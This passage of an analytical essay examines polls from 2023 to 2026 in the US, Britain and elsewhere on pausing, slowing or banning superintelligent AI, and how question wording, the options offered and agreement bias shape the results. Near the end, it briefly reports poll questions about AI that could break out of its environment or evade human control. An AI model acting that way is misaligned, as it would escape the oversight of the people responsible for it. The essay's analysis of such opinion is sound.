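In the same poll, 64% of respondents supported an immediate pause, a figure that is easy to confuse with the first 64%. This second figure comes from questions that asked respondents to rate several approaches separately. They could support any number of them, including ones that conflict.

Many respondents evidently supported more than one approach. The two most popular were slow, heavily regulated development and pharmaceutical-style regulation, with extensive testing before deployment. Software-style regulation came third, ahead of an immediate pause, even though most software is sold without official testing. People with low quiz scores ranked an immediate pause second, yet 39% of them supported unrestricted development, so some probably said yes to both. The separate ratings are therefore a good guide to the policies people would tolerate,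 but not to the ones they would choose.

The position question shows priorities better than a rating does because respondents could choose only one answer. It also gives more weight to weakly held views, since a person who leaned only slightly towards "never" counts the same as a committed opponent.

Asked what would actually happen, 67% of respondents thought companies would develop superhuman AI, and 23% thought technical limits or government would prevent it. At least 31% of the sample must therefore have opposed developing it for now but expected it to happen anyway. About half expected superhuman AI within five years. A person who thinks a technology is inevitable might back regulation as the realistic choice while privately preferring a ban, or might back a ban in a poll because doing so seems to have no downside.

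The Future of Life Institute describes the 2025 poll as, to its knowledge, the first large public survey specifically about American attitudes towards developing AGI and superintelligence. This leaves out GovAI's 2018 question about human-level AI and the two 2023 surveys that asked about preventing AI smarter than humans. The 2025 poll is much more detailed than any of those, and it let respondents choose between "never" and "not until it is safe", two positions that the earlier ban questions had combined.

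### Careful or fast

Other pollsters asked people to choose between slower and faster AI development. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a Harris poll in which 77% preferred that companies take their time over AI and avoid errors, even if breakthroughs came later, while 23% preferred earlier breakthroughs, even with some mistakes. In a Fox News poll of registered voters described by Balara (2025), eight in ten favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks, and two in ten favoured rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China.

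These results are weak evidence about whether people want a pause or a ban, because almost everyone favors getting things right. An AI company could endorse the careful option in either poll and keep its current plans. At most about a quarter of respondents chose an option that promised faster breakthroughs or a lead over China. In the Fox poll, support for going slower was higher among women, Democrats and voters under 30 than among men, Republicans and voters over 65. Voters in that poll were divided over who should regulate AI.

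Opinion of AI in general is more mixed. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 59.4% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would cross boundaries that should not be crossed, and 69.5% expected harmful unintended outcomes. Yet more thought it would make life better for the average person (45.4%) than worse (34.9%). Many Americans seem uneasy about AI without rejecting it outright. The questions were not specifically about superintelligence, which more people may reject outright.

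### The questions of September 2026

Within about two weeks in September 2026, several pollsters asked what should happen next with AI. By then, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run three of the largest AI developers, had called for slowing the development of advanced AI, as The Express Tribune noted. Respondents who wanted a slowdown were therefore agreeing with industry leaders as well as outside critics. President Trump opposed a slowdown, citing competition with China.

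The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Another Quinnipiac question, described in International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), asked about safety versus staying at the forefront of innovation. Public First asked two questions for Politico about the same choices. The AP-NORC Center asked about the current pace of AI development. The Associated Press reported the overall result, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) gives the split by party.

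| Pollster | Wording or options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options for what AI companies in the US should do | 30% stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down; 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no opinion |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development | 86% support; 9% oppose |
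| Quinnipiac, in International Business Times | Whether safety or staying at the forefront of AI innovation matters more | 81% safety; 14% innovation |
| Public First, in The Express Tribune | AI is "good enough" and development should pause to reduce risks, or development should continue because of the benefits | 48% pause; 31% continue |
| Public First, in Sputnik | Accept the US falling behind other countries to make AI safer, or take the risk to keep the lead | 43% accept; 37% take the risk |
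| AP-NORC, in the Associated Press | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow |
| YouGov for CBS News | Slowing or stopping AI development | Most want to slow it, not stop it |

In polls taken two weeks apart, 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents and 48% of Public First's would halt development. Public First's question had no middle option, so people who wanted AI companies to slow down had to choose between a pause, carrying on and not giving an opinion. That difference alone could account for the gap. If the two samples held identical views, all of Quinnipiac's 30% would have picked the pause, and the remaining 18 points would have come from about four in ten of the 47% who preferred a slowdown in Quinnipiac's poll. The rest of that group would be among the 31% in Public First's poll who wanted to continue or the 21% who chose neither.

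The two polls also described the halt differently. Quinnipiac's would last until somebody could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, which is a weaker condition than proof and might take only months. Public First set no end date but told respondents that AI is already "good enough". That phrase would appeal to people who are satisfied with the AI they use, whether or not they fear extinction. Public First also recruited its sample online, while Quinnipiac called random phone numbers, so some of the gap may be unrelated to wording.

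Support for prioritizing safety also varied with the wording of the question. In Quinnipiac's poll, respondents preferred safety to staying at the forefront of innovation by 81% to 14%. But when Public First spelled out that safety might mean the United States falling behind other countries, only a plurality accepted that, by 43% to 37%. The two sacrifices are nearly the same, but falling behind rivals sounds worse than giving up a place at the forefront.

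Independent safety standards have the highest support in the table, at 86%, and are the least demanding proposal, because companies could still build any system that met them. Someone could support them while wanting superintelligence as soon as possible, or while expecting that no superintelligent system would ever pass.

A further poll reportedly found 68% support for a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI development. This doesn't contradict Quinnipiac's 30%, because the question was about a single bill rather than a choice among speeds. As with the ban questions of 2023, a voter who would rather have a slowdown can still back a pause bill if the alternative seems to be no law at all.

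### Judging the pace and choosing a policy

The most common question is whether AI is developing too fast, and the results vary. In mid-September, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. Later that month, AP-NORC found that 64% of adults thought so. TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* gives a figure of 71%, from a 2026 YouGov poll for the Economist. AP-NORC's figure is probably the most reliable of the three, because it comes from interviews with 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel and has a margin of error of 2.9 points.

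People who say AI is developing too fast don't necessarily support a policy to slow it. A parent may feel that schools can't keep up, and a worker may worry about finding another job, without either wanting the government to intervene in AI research. Other people seem to want a slowdown although they don't find the current pace too fast. At least 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop, 13 points more than the share who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly. Both pollsters drew random samples of adults, so the gap is most likely due to the different questions. Some people may consider the pace "about right" so far but want more caution with the powerful systems that Quinnipiac mentioned.

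Concern about the pace of AI development is more common among Democrats than Republicans, but it is common in both parties. According to Labow, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. In the Politico poll, 58% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 44% of those who voted for Donald Trump backed a pause, although Trump himself opposed slowing down. Labow also found that similar shares of both parties gave high priority to keeping AI under human control. About eight in ten adults called this extremely or very important, compared with about half for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China.

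In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could do a good job. People who want a slowdown may therefore hesitate to support a particular plan once they hear which politicians are behind it.

### How large each group is

The most direct evidence on support for a permanent ban on superintelligence is a Bryson Gillette poll in which 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. This is a single poll, commissioned by an organisation that campaigns for a prohibition, and its sample was probably not fully random. It is also about a year older than the September 2026 polls, and other measures suggest that Americans have become more worried since. The true share could easily be ten points higher or lower. The 63% who backed bans in 2023 is not a comparable figure, because those respondents could not choose a temporary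 halt. Only 17% say that expert-level AI should never be developed, so most Americans who distrust the technology would still not rule out AI as capable as a human expert.

Support for a halt that could end depends more on the alternatives. In the 2025 poll, where people could also choose "never", 34% supported such a halt for superhuman AI. If the 30% who chose "never" would accept it as better than nothing, as seems likely, support is up to 64%. Support for halting all powerful AI systems is lower when people can choose a slowdown instead, at 30% in Quinnipiac's poll. Support was 48% in Public First's poll, where the alternative was to continue.

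When pollsters offer both a slowdown and a stop, a slowdown is the most popular option. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% chose it, and CBS News found the same preference. Adding those who would stop development altogether brings Quinnipiac's total for slower development to at least 77%. A slowdown does well partly because it is a middle option and respondents don't have to say how much slower. Some supporters may want an extra month of testing and others a ten-year delay.

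People who want no change or faster development are the smallest group in most of the recent polls. Their share was 16% for superhuman AI in 2025 and at most 23% in Quinnipiac's poll. It was 31% when the only alternative was a pause, and 35% if we count everyone who told AP-NORC that the pace was about right or too slow. None of the polls from 2025 or 2026 found a majority for this position, but half of the respondents in the 2023 Public First poll listed by AI Impacts chose the same pace or a faster one.

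These estimates concern different technologies. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems", Public First about more advanced AI, and AP-NORC about AI technology in general, which includes products that people already use and like. Someone who wants ordinary AI to continue at its current pace but superintelligence never to exist would count as satisfied in one poll and as an opponent in another. The polls also can't be used to measure the rise in caution between 2025 and 2026, because none of the September 2026 pollsters repeated the 2025 question about superhuman AI.

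## How wording, information and competing concerns change the answers

Comparing separate polls can only suggest why their answers differ, because the polls usually differ in more than wording. Split-sample experiments, which give different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups, can measure the effect of a change. Some researchers also give each group a different text to read. Most experiments on AI risk have found that rephrasing a question or showing people a short article changes opinions only a little. Answers change far more when respondents are given different options to choose from.

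### Rivalry with China

GovAI's 2018 survey, reported in Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), included an experiment on competition with China. All respondents first read that leading analysts believe an AI arms race between the United States and China is beginning. A control group read nothing else, while the other respondents each read one of three short news articles. One quoted a national security official and argued for heavy investment to stay ahead. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave much the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

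Everyone then rated two statements: that the US should invest more in military AI even if this made the race worse, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant losing some advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so a person's view of one policy hardly predicted their view of the other.

Only the Musk article had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment but not increasing agreement with cooperation. Zhang and Dafoe call the drop slight in their summary and give it as "27%" in the main text, which probably means 0.27 points on the agreement scale. The drop may be due to chance. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons, and six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one false positive. The Hawking article contained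 nearly the same warning and had no measurable effect.

International questions still divide Americans more than most questions about AI safety. In the May 2026 Fox News poll that Balara describes, six in ten Democrats preferred coordinating with other countries on AI, and six in ten Republicans preferred acting independently.

### Small changes in phrasing

Zhang and Dafoe also asked separate groups whether AI, robots, or both together need careful management. About 82% agreed overall, and the wording made no detectable difference. Another experiment asked whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate, with some groups given a time frame of 10, 20 or 50 years. The answers again hardly varied. This is less reassuring, because a forecast should depend on how far ahead it looks. People may have answered from a general feeling about automation and ignored the time frame.

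For some questions, answers that stay stable when the wording changes are a sign that respondents aren't thinking about the details. But stability is more informative when the wording includes an argument. In April 2023, YouGov asked separate groups about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, with different introductions, and support ranged from 58% to 61%. Among those who saw a short case against the pause, 60% supported it and 21% opposed it.

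In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) polled 2,444 adults for Rethink Priorities using a more neutral introduction. One of YouGov's versions had said that more than 1,000 technology leaders wanted a pause. Elsey and Moss said only that "some" did, and that others disagreed. In their poll, 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it, with most of the rest neutral. Among people who took a side, about two-thirds supported the pause, compared with about three-quarters in YouGov's two-sided version.

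Elsey and Moss's poll also contradicted an earlier one by Monmouth. In January 2023, Monmouth found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm and 41% expected more harm than good. Three months later, Elsey and Moss found 48% expecting more good and 31% more harm. Several differences between the polls could explain the gap. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which sounds more threatening, and offered fewer answer options. It also polled by phone, while Elsey and Moss polled online.

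### What reading about the risks does

Critics have long argued that warnings about extinction distract the public from problems AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three 2024 experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with opening sentences about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none.

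The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about present harms did not consistently drop, and participants considered those harms much more likely throughout. Hoes and Gilardi also asked how significant each outcome would be if it happened, and participants rated existential risks about the same as immediate ones. Many participants had probably not thought much about what a catastrophe would involve, since it is hard to believe they would otherwise consider the two equally grave.

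A longer text can have a larger effect. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) paid Americans in early 2026 to read excerpts from published articles and answer questions before and afterwards. Among the 97 people in the analysis who read about severe dangers from AI, views of its effect on society became much more negative. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was about 147,000 to 1 in favour of a real change.

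These readers also became less confident in safety testing, but the evidence on whether they worried more about losing control of AI was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after on both topics, always in the same order, so part of any apparent change could come from the difference in questions. The result on AI's overall effect doesn't have this problem.

The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI. Some explanations made AI sound human, for example by referring to how models "think", while others used plainer terms and referred to the mechanisms behind the models. The choice of wording had little or no effect on nearly every opinion in the study. The information in a text seems to affect opinions more than whether the text makes AI sound like a person.

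Arguments for AI risk do not always raise people's estimates of that risk. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* asked roughly 570 Americans how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, before and after showing them one argument for the risk. In a small first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimate while 7 raised it. In the main round, without counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate rose by only 1.3 points.

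The researchers also included a dummy argument, which was only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It ranked third from bottom of the eleven arguments at raising respondents' estimates of the risk, but they rated it the third most compelling. The argument that many experts see a substantial risk ranked last at raising estimates. Its example of what experts believe was 5%, and respondents' average estimate was already 24%, so some of them may have sensibly lowered theirs. The poll was informal and AI Impacts did not check the data carefully, but the results suggest that people who call an argument convincing have not necessarily been persuaded by it.

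### Before and after a talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then raised counterarguments in a conversation with him that lasted about 35 minutes, after which Soares took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's views at the start and at the end.

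They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges. Among the 89 who answered both times, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares give as a rise from 50% to 70%. The median makes the change look bigger than it was, because a median of ranges tends to move by a whole range or not at all. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 (61%) chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one the second time, and 6 chose a lower one.

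Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who said they had previously heard a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when the discussion could have changed how much people thought they had known.

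People who choose to spend an evening on this subject are a poor guide to public opinion. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (96% did afterwards), compared with 70% of US voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The before-and-after results cover only about half of the roughly 180 people present, and those who found the talk unconvincing may have been less inclined to fill in a second survey. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares had no comparison group and did not measure whether the change lasted.

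The bias could run in either direction. People who had never heard the case might move further than this audience, which started at 50% and had less room to rise, or they might dismiss the case as science fiction. The study is decent evidence that an hour of discussion can move interested listeners, especially new ones, but it doesn't show how the same hour would affect a random sample of voters.

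### Changing the alternatives

In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, reports how 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. It surveyed them through opt-in panels on 10–11 June 2026.

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% standards, 21% ban |
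| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| A ban on local data centres or data centres with no AI rules | 57% ban, 21% no rules |
| A ban on local data centres or data centres with AI safeguards | 38% ban, 47% safeguards |

Support for the same ban on more powerful AI was 63% when respondents compared it with one alternative and 21% when they compared it with another. A campaigner could quote either figure accurately. The AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% as mostly a rejection of having no regulation, which seems right. The results for data centres follow the same pattern.

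The Institute also says that it presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but in the exact questions, published in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), none of the three pairs about AI systems includes an argument against standards. The option for standards includes measures to stop AI from helping people build bioweapons and from evading human control, and it mentions no drawbacks. The option for no regulation puts all responsibility for illegal activity on users and omits its supporters' arguments, such as faster medical progress or staying ahead of China.

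The comparison is also unfair to a ban. People who want one usually doubt that anybody knows how to keep a very powerful AI under control, but the standards option reads as though companies could do so if told to. The proposed ban covered everything more powerful than today's AI and would last only until research proved more powerful systems safe, so a voter could reject it and still oppose superintelligence. If voters saw the questions in their published order, they had also just agreed or disagreed with statements about losing control of AI and the need for an "off switch".

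Other questions in the survey were more balanced and gave voters arguments from both sides. On these, 65% supported a formal safety review before release and 19% opposed it. Support was 59% to 23% for government testing focused on national security, and 55% to 26% for working with other countries on shared standards. These majorities are smaller than 78%, but the policies differ, so the arguments may not be the reason. The results are still better evidence than the 78% that voters want oversight.

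In its press material, the AI Policy Institute prefers the comparison that regulation wins more easily. Its *New Polling* reports that 81% of voters in states with competitive Senate races want "regulatory guardrails", against 6% who favour no regulation. To its credit, the Institute published its full questionnaire in June. Readers could not otherwise have checked how it described the options.

### How much AI matters to voters

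Elsey and Moss suspected that many people who tell pollsters they are "concerned" about extinction do not actively worry about it. So they asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, and 72% said only a little or not at all. When asked to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI.

AI was still a minor voting issue in June 2026, when only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll put it among their top two issues. AI's importance was low in both surveys, but Elsey and Moss had not asked about votes, so we can't tell from the two whether it became more important to voters in between. Both surveys came before the industry warnings of September 2026.

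Voters expect this to change. In the June survey by the AI Policy Institute, 74% thought AI would become a more important political issue and 15% a less important one. Someone can make that forecast about politics in general without planning to vote differently. Pollsters who discussed the results with The Argument thought opinion could move quickly once people felt the effects. They compared AI to abortion, where polls failed to show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. Voters in their poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which they said were the two most exposed to AI.

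Campaigners have concluded that they should talk about something other than extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that existential risk did badly because people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate to a danger without precedent, but they did not test this explanation.

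The method ranks messages against each other, so the losing theme might still persuade people when they see it alone. Three sentences are also a small sample of the possible messages about extinction. A single odd message about AI as a therapist pulled down the whole mental health score. Still, after focus groups in July and August, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) similarly advises campaigners to begin with jobs, data centres and harm to children, and to leave catastrophe until the end.

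### Agreement bias

Several of the highest figures for public caution come from agree-or-disagree statements, which are prone to agreement bias, the tendency to agree regardless of content. If a share $b$ of respondents agree with anything, and a share $t$ of the others really hold the view, the poll will show

$$b+(1-b)t$$

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. If a fifth of the sample would have agreed with any statement, about 78% of the rest still agreed with this one. For agreement among the rest to fall below half, more than 64% of the sample would have to be people who agree with anything, so the tendency to agree can't explain the majority by itself. Leading language is a separate problem. In another question, respondents were told that there is "a serious risk of losing control" and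 then asked whether Congress should ensure it is addressed, and 84% agreed.

Surveys can detect the bias by including statements that point in opposite directions. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 that did this. In that survey, 26.5% agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits, while 49.5% disagreed. On the opposite claim, that AI's benefits would make it irresponsible *not* to create it, 35.6% agreed and 33.8% disagreed.

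At most 8.6% of people in this survey can have agreed with every statement, since only that share agreed that AI never makes things up if it is connected to the internet. The bias toward agreeing may be stronger on superintelligence, because most people know less about it than about chatbots' mistakes.

In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 49.5% rejected the idea that creating AI is wrong. The true share is probably at least that high, since the question format favours agreement. But the survey had described AI with examples such as self-driving cars and music recommendations. In the Future of Life Institute poll, which ended two days before that survey began, 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Many people may well believe both that creating AI is not wrong and that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

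### Do people have a settled view?

Most people probably have no settled opinion on superintelligence. Elsey and Moss warned in 2023 that surveys on such an unfamiliar subject may produce "pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot when asked. People may also have different technologies in mind. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* describes interviews with 500 adults and argues that this is why Ipsos found Americans evenly split on AI products while Pew found far more concern than excitement. Support for a ban is not firm either, since it drops by 42 points when the alternative improves.

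The usual reply is that opinion leans the same way however pollsters ask. More people supported a pause than opposed it in all four versions of the question from 2023. The AI Policy Institute found majorities of 59% to 78% for federal oversight in eight differently worded questions. Answers to an identical question have also been steady over time. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was the same in 2023 and June 2026, and stayed within two points of that level in between.

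This reply is convincing for oversight and much less so for superintelligence. One campaigning organisation wrote all eight of those questions, and Pew asked about AI in daily life. Totals can also stay steady while individuals change their minds in opposite directions, as they did in the AI Impacts poll. Most Americans probably have a lasting wariness of AI and want somebody to check what the companies are doing. They apply that attitude to whichever proposal a pollster describes. Few have had to choose between strict rules and a ban on superintelligence, and polls are a weak guide to what they would decide after hearing real campaigns on both sides.

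Party loyalty could also change the answers. If party leaders took opposite sides on superintelligence, voters without a firm view of their own might follow them. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, though, similar shares of Democrats (84%) and Republicans (83%) agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can control it. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy to find out why AI has not become a strongly polarising issue.

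## Public opinion outside the United States

Campaigners often cite American polls as evidence of what "the public" or even "humanity" wants. Pollsters have surveyed people in dozens of other countries, but mostly about the AI they already use. Britain is the main exception, with several polls that mention superintelligence directly. People in Asia and Latin America tend to be more hopeful about AI than Americans, but there is very little evidence on whether they would want anyone to build superintelligence.

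### Gallup, Ipsos and Pew

In 2026, Gallup is asking people in more than 140 countries about AI, in partnership with Microsoft, which sells AI products. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), published in September, gives results for the first 37 countries. In 34 of them, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

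Gallup first drafted a question on whether AI made people "more hopeful or more worried" about the future. In test interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain, many refused to choose. One Indian participant said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". The final questionnaire therefore uses separate yes-or-no questions about whether AI makes people feel happy, sad, worried and so on, according to Lau and Nugroho in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*. The survey also covers awareness, use, trust and expected impact, but not extinction or superintelligence.

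People who use AI often generally trust it more and worry about it less. Yet worry is highest in several wealthy Western countries where many people use AI every day, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Both can be true. Suppose 50% of daily users and 60% of other people worry in one country, and 30% and 40% do in another. Daily users worry less in both countries, but overall worry is higher in the first, however many users it has. Gallup's data don't establish whether using AI reassures people or whether people who were never worried are more willing to use it.

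"West" may also be too broad a category. Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who wrote up the results, told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta ranked near the top for worry, but he had not yet seen results from Germany or France. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, which reports an August 2025 poll in nine countries, suggests that those two may differ. About 38% of Britons and Americans had a negative view of AI and 25% had a positive one, while 37% of Spaniards had a positive view and 21% a negative one. People in all four English-speaking countries were more pessimistic than people in the five western European countries about whether AI's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

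The Ipsos survey of 32 countries covers an even narrower subject: whether products and services that use AI make people excited and, separately, whether they make them nervous. On average, 50% said they were nervous and nearly as many said they were excited. These were often the same people, according to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026). Excitement was more common in Asia and Latin America, and nervousness in Europe and North America. Britons were among the more nervous: 62% said they were nervous and 29% excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. Ipsos normally interviews about 500 or 1,000 people per country and Gallup's World Poll about 1,000, so small differences between two countries mean little.

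Pew's results look gloomier than Gallup's. Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* (2025) covers 25 countries and reports that a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 16% were more excited, and 42% felt both equally. The median is the figure for the middle country, so each country counts equally regardless of population. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes another Pew survey, covering 37 countries, which was released in September 2026, five days before Gallup published.

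Much of this contrast comes from differences in the questions. Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, whereas Gallup let them report both happiness and worry. Pew's 2026 headline was also about jobs, and people can expect job losses but still like using a chatbot. Gallup asked only people who had heard of AI, a median of 81%, about their feelings, so those results exclude about a fifth of adults in a typical country.

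### Problems of comparison

All three organisations find more worry in rich countries. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* reports that, in earlier Ipsos polling, every country with a national income per person below about $36,000 expected more benefits than drawbacks from AI. Singapore was an exception among rich countries because it was also optimistic.

This pattern may result from how Ipsos finds its respondents. It polls online, and in countries such as India or Indonesia an online sample mainly reaches people who are more urban, educated and prosperous than the rest of the population. If such people like AI more, the polls will overstate optimism in poorer countries. But Pew Research Center (2025) interviewed people face to face in India, Indonesia and Kenya, among other countries, and also found concern more widespread in rich countries. The pattern is therefore probably real,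 although online polls may exaggerate it.

Translation is a further problem because people have different ideas of what AI is. In Gallup's test interviews, most people took it to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". An abstract definition confused people, so Gallup instead listed common uses and named tools familiar in each country. Pollsters can't define superintelligence that way because there is no product to name. They would have to use the kind of abstract description that confused Gallup's participants and translate it into dozens of languages.

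Answering habits also vary between countries. People in some countries may be more inclined to agree with any statement, which would raise both of Ipsos' figures, for excitement and for nervousness. People who agree with everything add equally to both, so they can shrink the gap between the figures but can't reverse it. The balance within each country is therefore safer to compare than either figure alone. In other countries, many people avoid taking sides. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a nine-country survey in which 41% to 45% of Germans, French, Poles, Italians and Hungarians were neutral about AI or didn't know.

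### British polls on superintelligence and extinction

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has commissioned at least two British polls from YouGov. It published the results in *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) and *2025 Poll Results* (2025), the second of which surveyed 2,344 adults. Public First, a research company, asked about superintelligence for *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024), which the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, published as *2024 State of AI UK* (2024). YouGov ran its own poll in December 2025, in which 1,287 people answered the general questions. The wording below follows the published summaries.

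| Date | Pollster and sponsor | Proposal or question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | YouGov for ControlAI | Public policy should prevent superintelligent AI from emerging | 60% agree |
| 2024 | Public First | Trying to create a superintelligence is a good idea | 21% agree |
| 2024 | Public First | Ban new research into AI | 17% want it now; 40% call it a bad idea |
| January 2025 | YouGov for ControlAI | Halt the quick development of superintelligence | 73% support |
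| January 2025 | YouGov for ControlAI | Prohibit AI that could become smarter than humans | 60% support |
| December 2025 | YouGov | Concern that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity | 75% concerned, including 29% very concerned |

The 73% support for halting the "quick" development of superintelligence is the weakest evidence for a ban, because it could include people who want companies to develop it slowly. The 60% support for prohibiting AI smarter than humans is more relevant, and it is close to the 63% of Americans who backed such a ban in 2023. However, it could also include people who would accept such AI once it is safe, since ControlAI's summary mentions no option to wait until then.

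ControlAI also found 75% support for banning AI that could break out of its environment and 63% for banning AI that could recursively improve itself. An AI that breaks out sounds like a malfunction, which few people would defend, whereas greater intelligence could also be useful. According to the technology site BGR, the January poll came with a statement from 16 British lawmakers calling for regulation of superintelligence.

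Public First's respondents were also wary of superintelligence, but few wanted to stop AI research now. A ban on new research was the only policy in the poll that more people called a bad idea than wanted immediately, although around half were open to it at some point. Such a ban would also stop other work, such as medical AI, so support for it is a poor measure of opposition to superintelligence. The 21% figure doesn't mean that everyone else was opposed, because some people were unsure. Many had probably never considered the question, since 40% had not known that leading AI companies were trying to build superintelligence.

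Dupont and colleagues also asked what would happen if somebody developed a superintelligent AI within thirty years. Of their respondents, 70% thought people would use it to create new weapons, and 38% thought it would actively seek to destroy human civilisation. About 27% expected it to radically speed up economic growth. Separately, 24% thought there was more than a one in ten chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction within a century. About 34% said the same of climate change, and 14% of an asteroid.

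As in the United States, far fewer people choose AI as a threat when the question also lists other dangers. YouGov has repeatedly asked Britons about the most likely causes of human extinction. The share choosing robots or AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% in mid-2023 (YouGov, 2023). Nuclear war was still far ahead at 55%. In August 2025, no more than 16% chose AI in any of the nine countries YouGov surveyed, including Britain. Four months later, when YouGov asked about AI alone, 75% of Britons were concerned that it could eventually threaten humanity.

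In Britain, too, only a minority think first of the threat to human survival when AI comes up. The share was 18% in YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, from the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, while half thought first of everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society. But earlier that year, 64% had said the government should make contingency plans for threats from robots and AI, up from 44% in 2022. These results suggest that many Britons want the government to prepare for such threats even if they don't think of them first.

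### China, India and continental Europe

The most detailed Chinese survey on extinction risk from AI covers only students at two elite universities. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, collected 1,028 responses from Tsinghua and Peking universities. Of the respondents, 17% agreed that AI could pose an extinction-level threat and 64% disagreed. When asked about a worldwide pause of at least six months on developing large AI systems, 35% supported it and 43% opposed it. In polls a year earlier, at least half of Americans had supported a similar pause.

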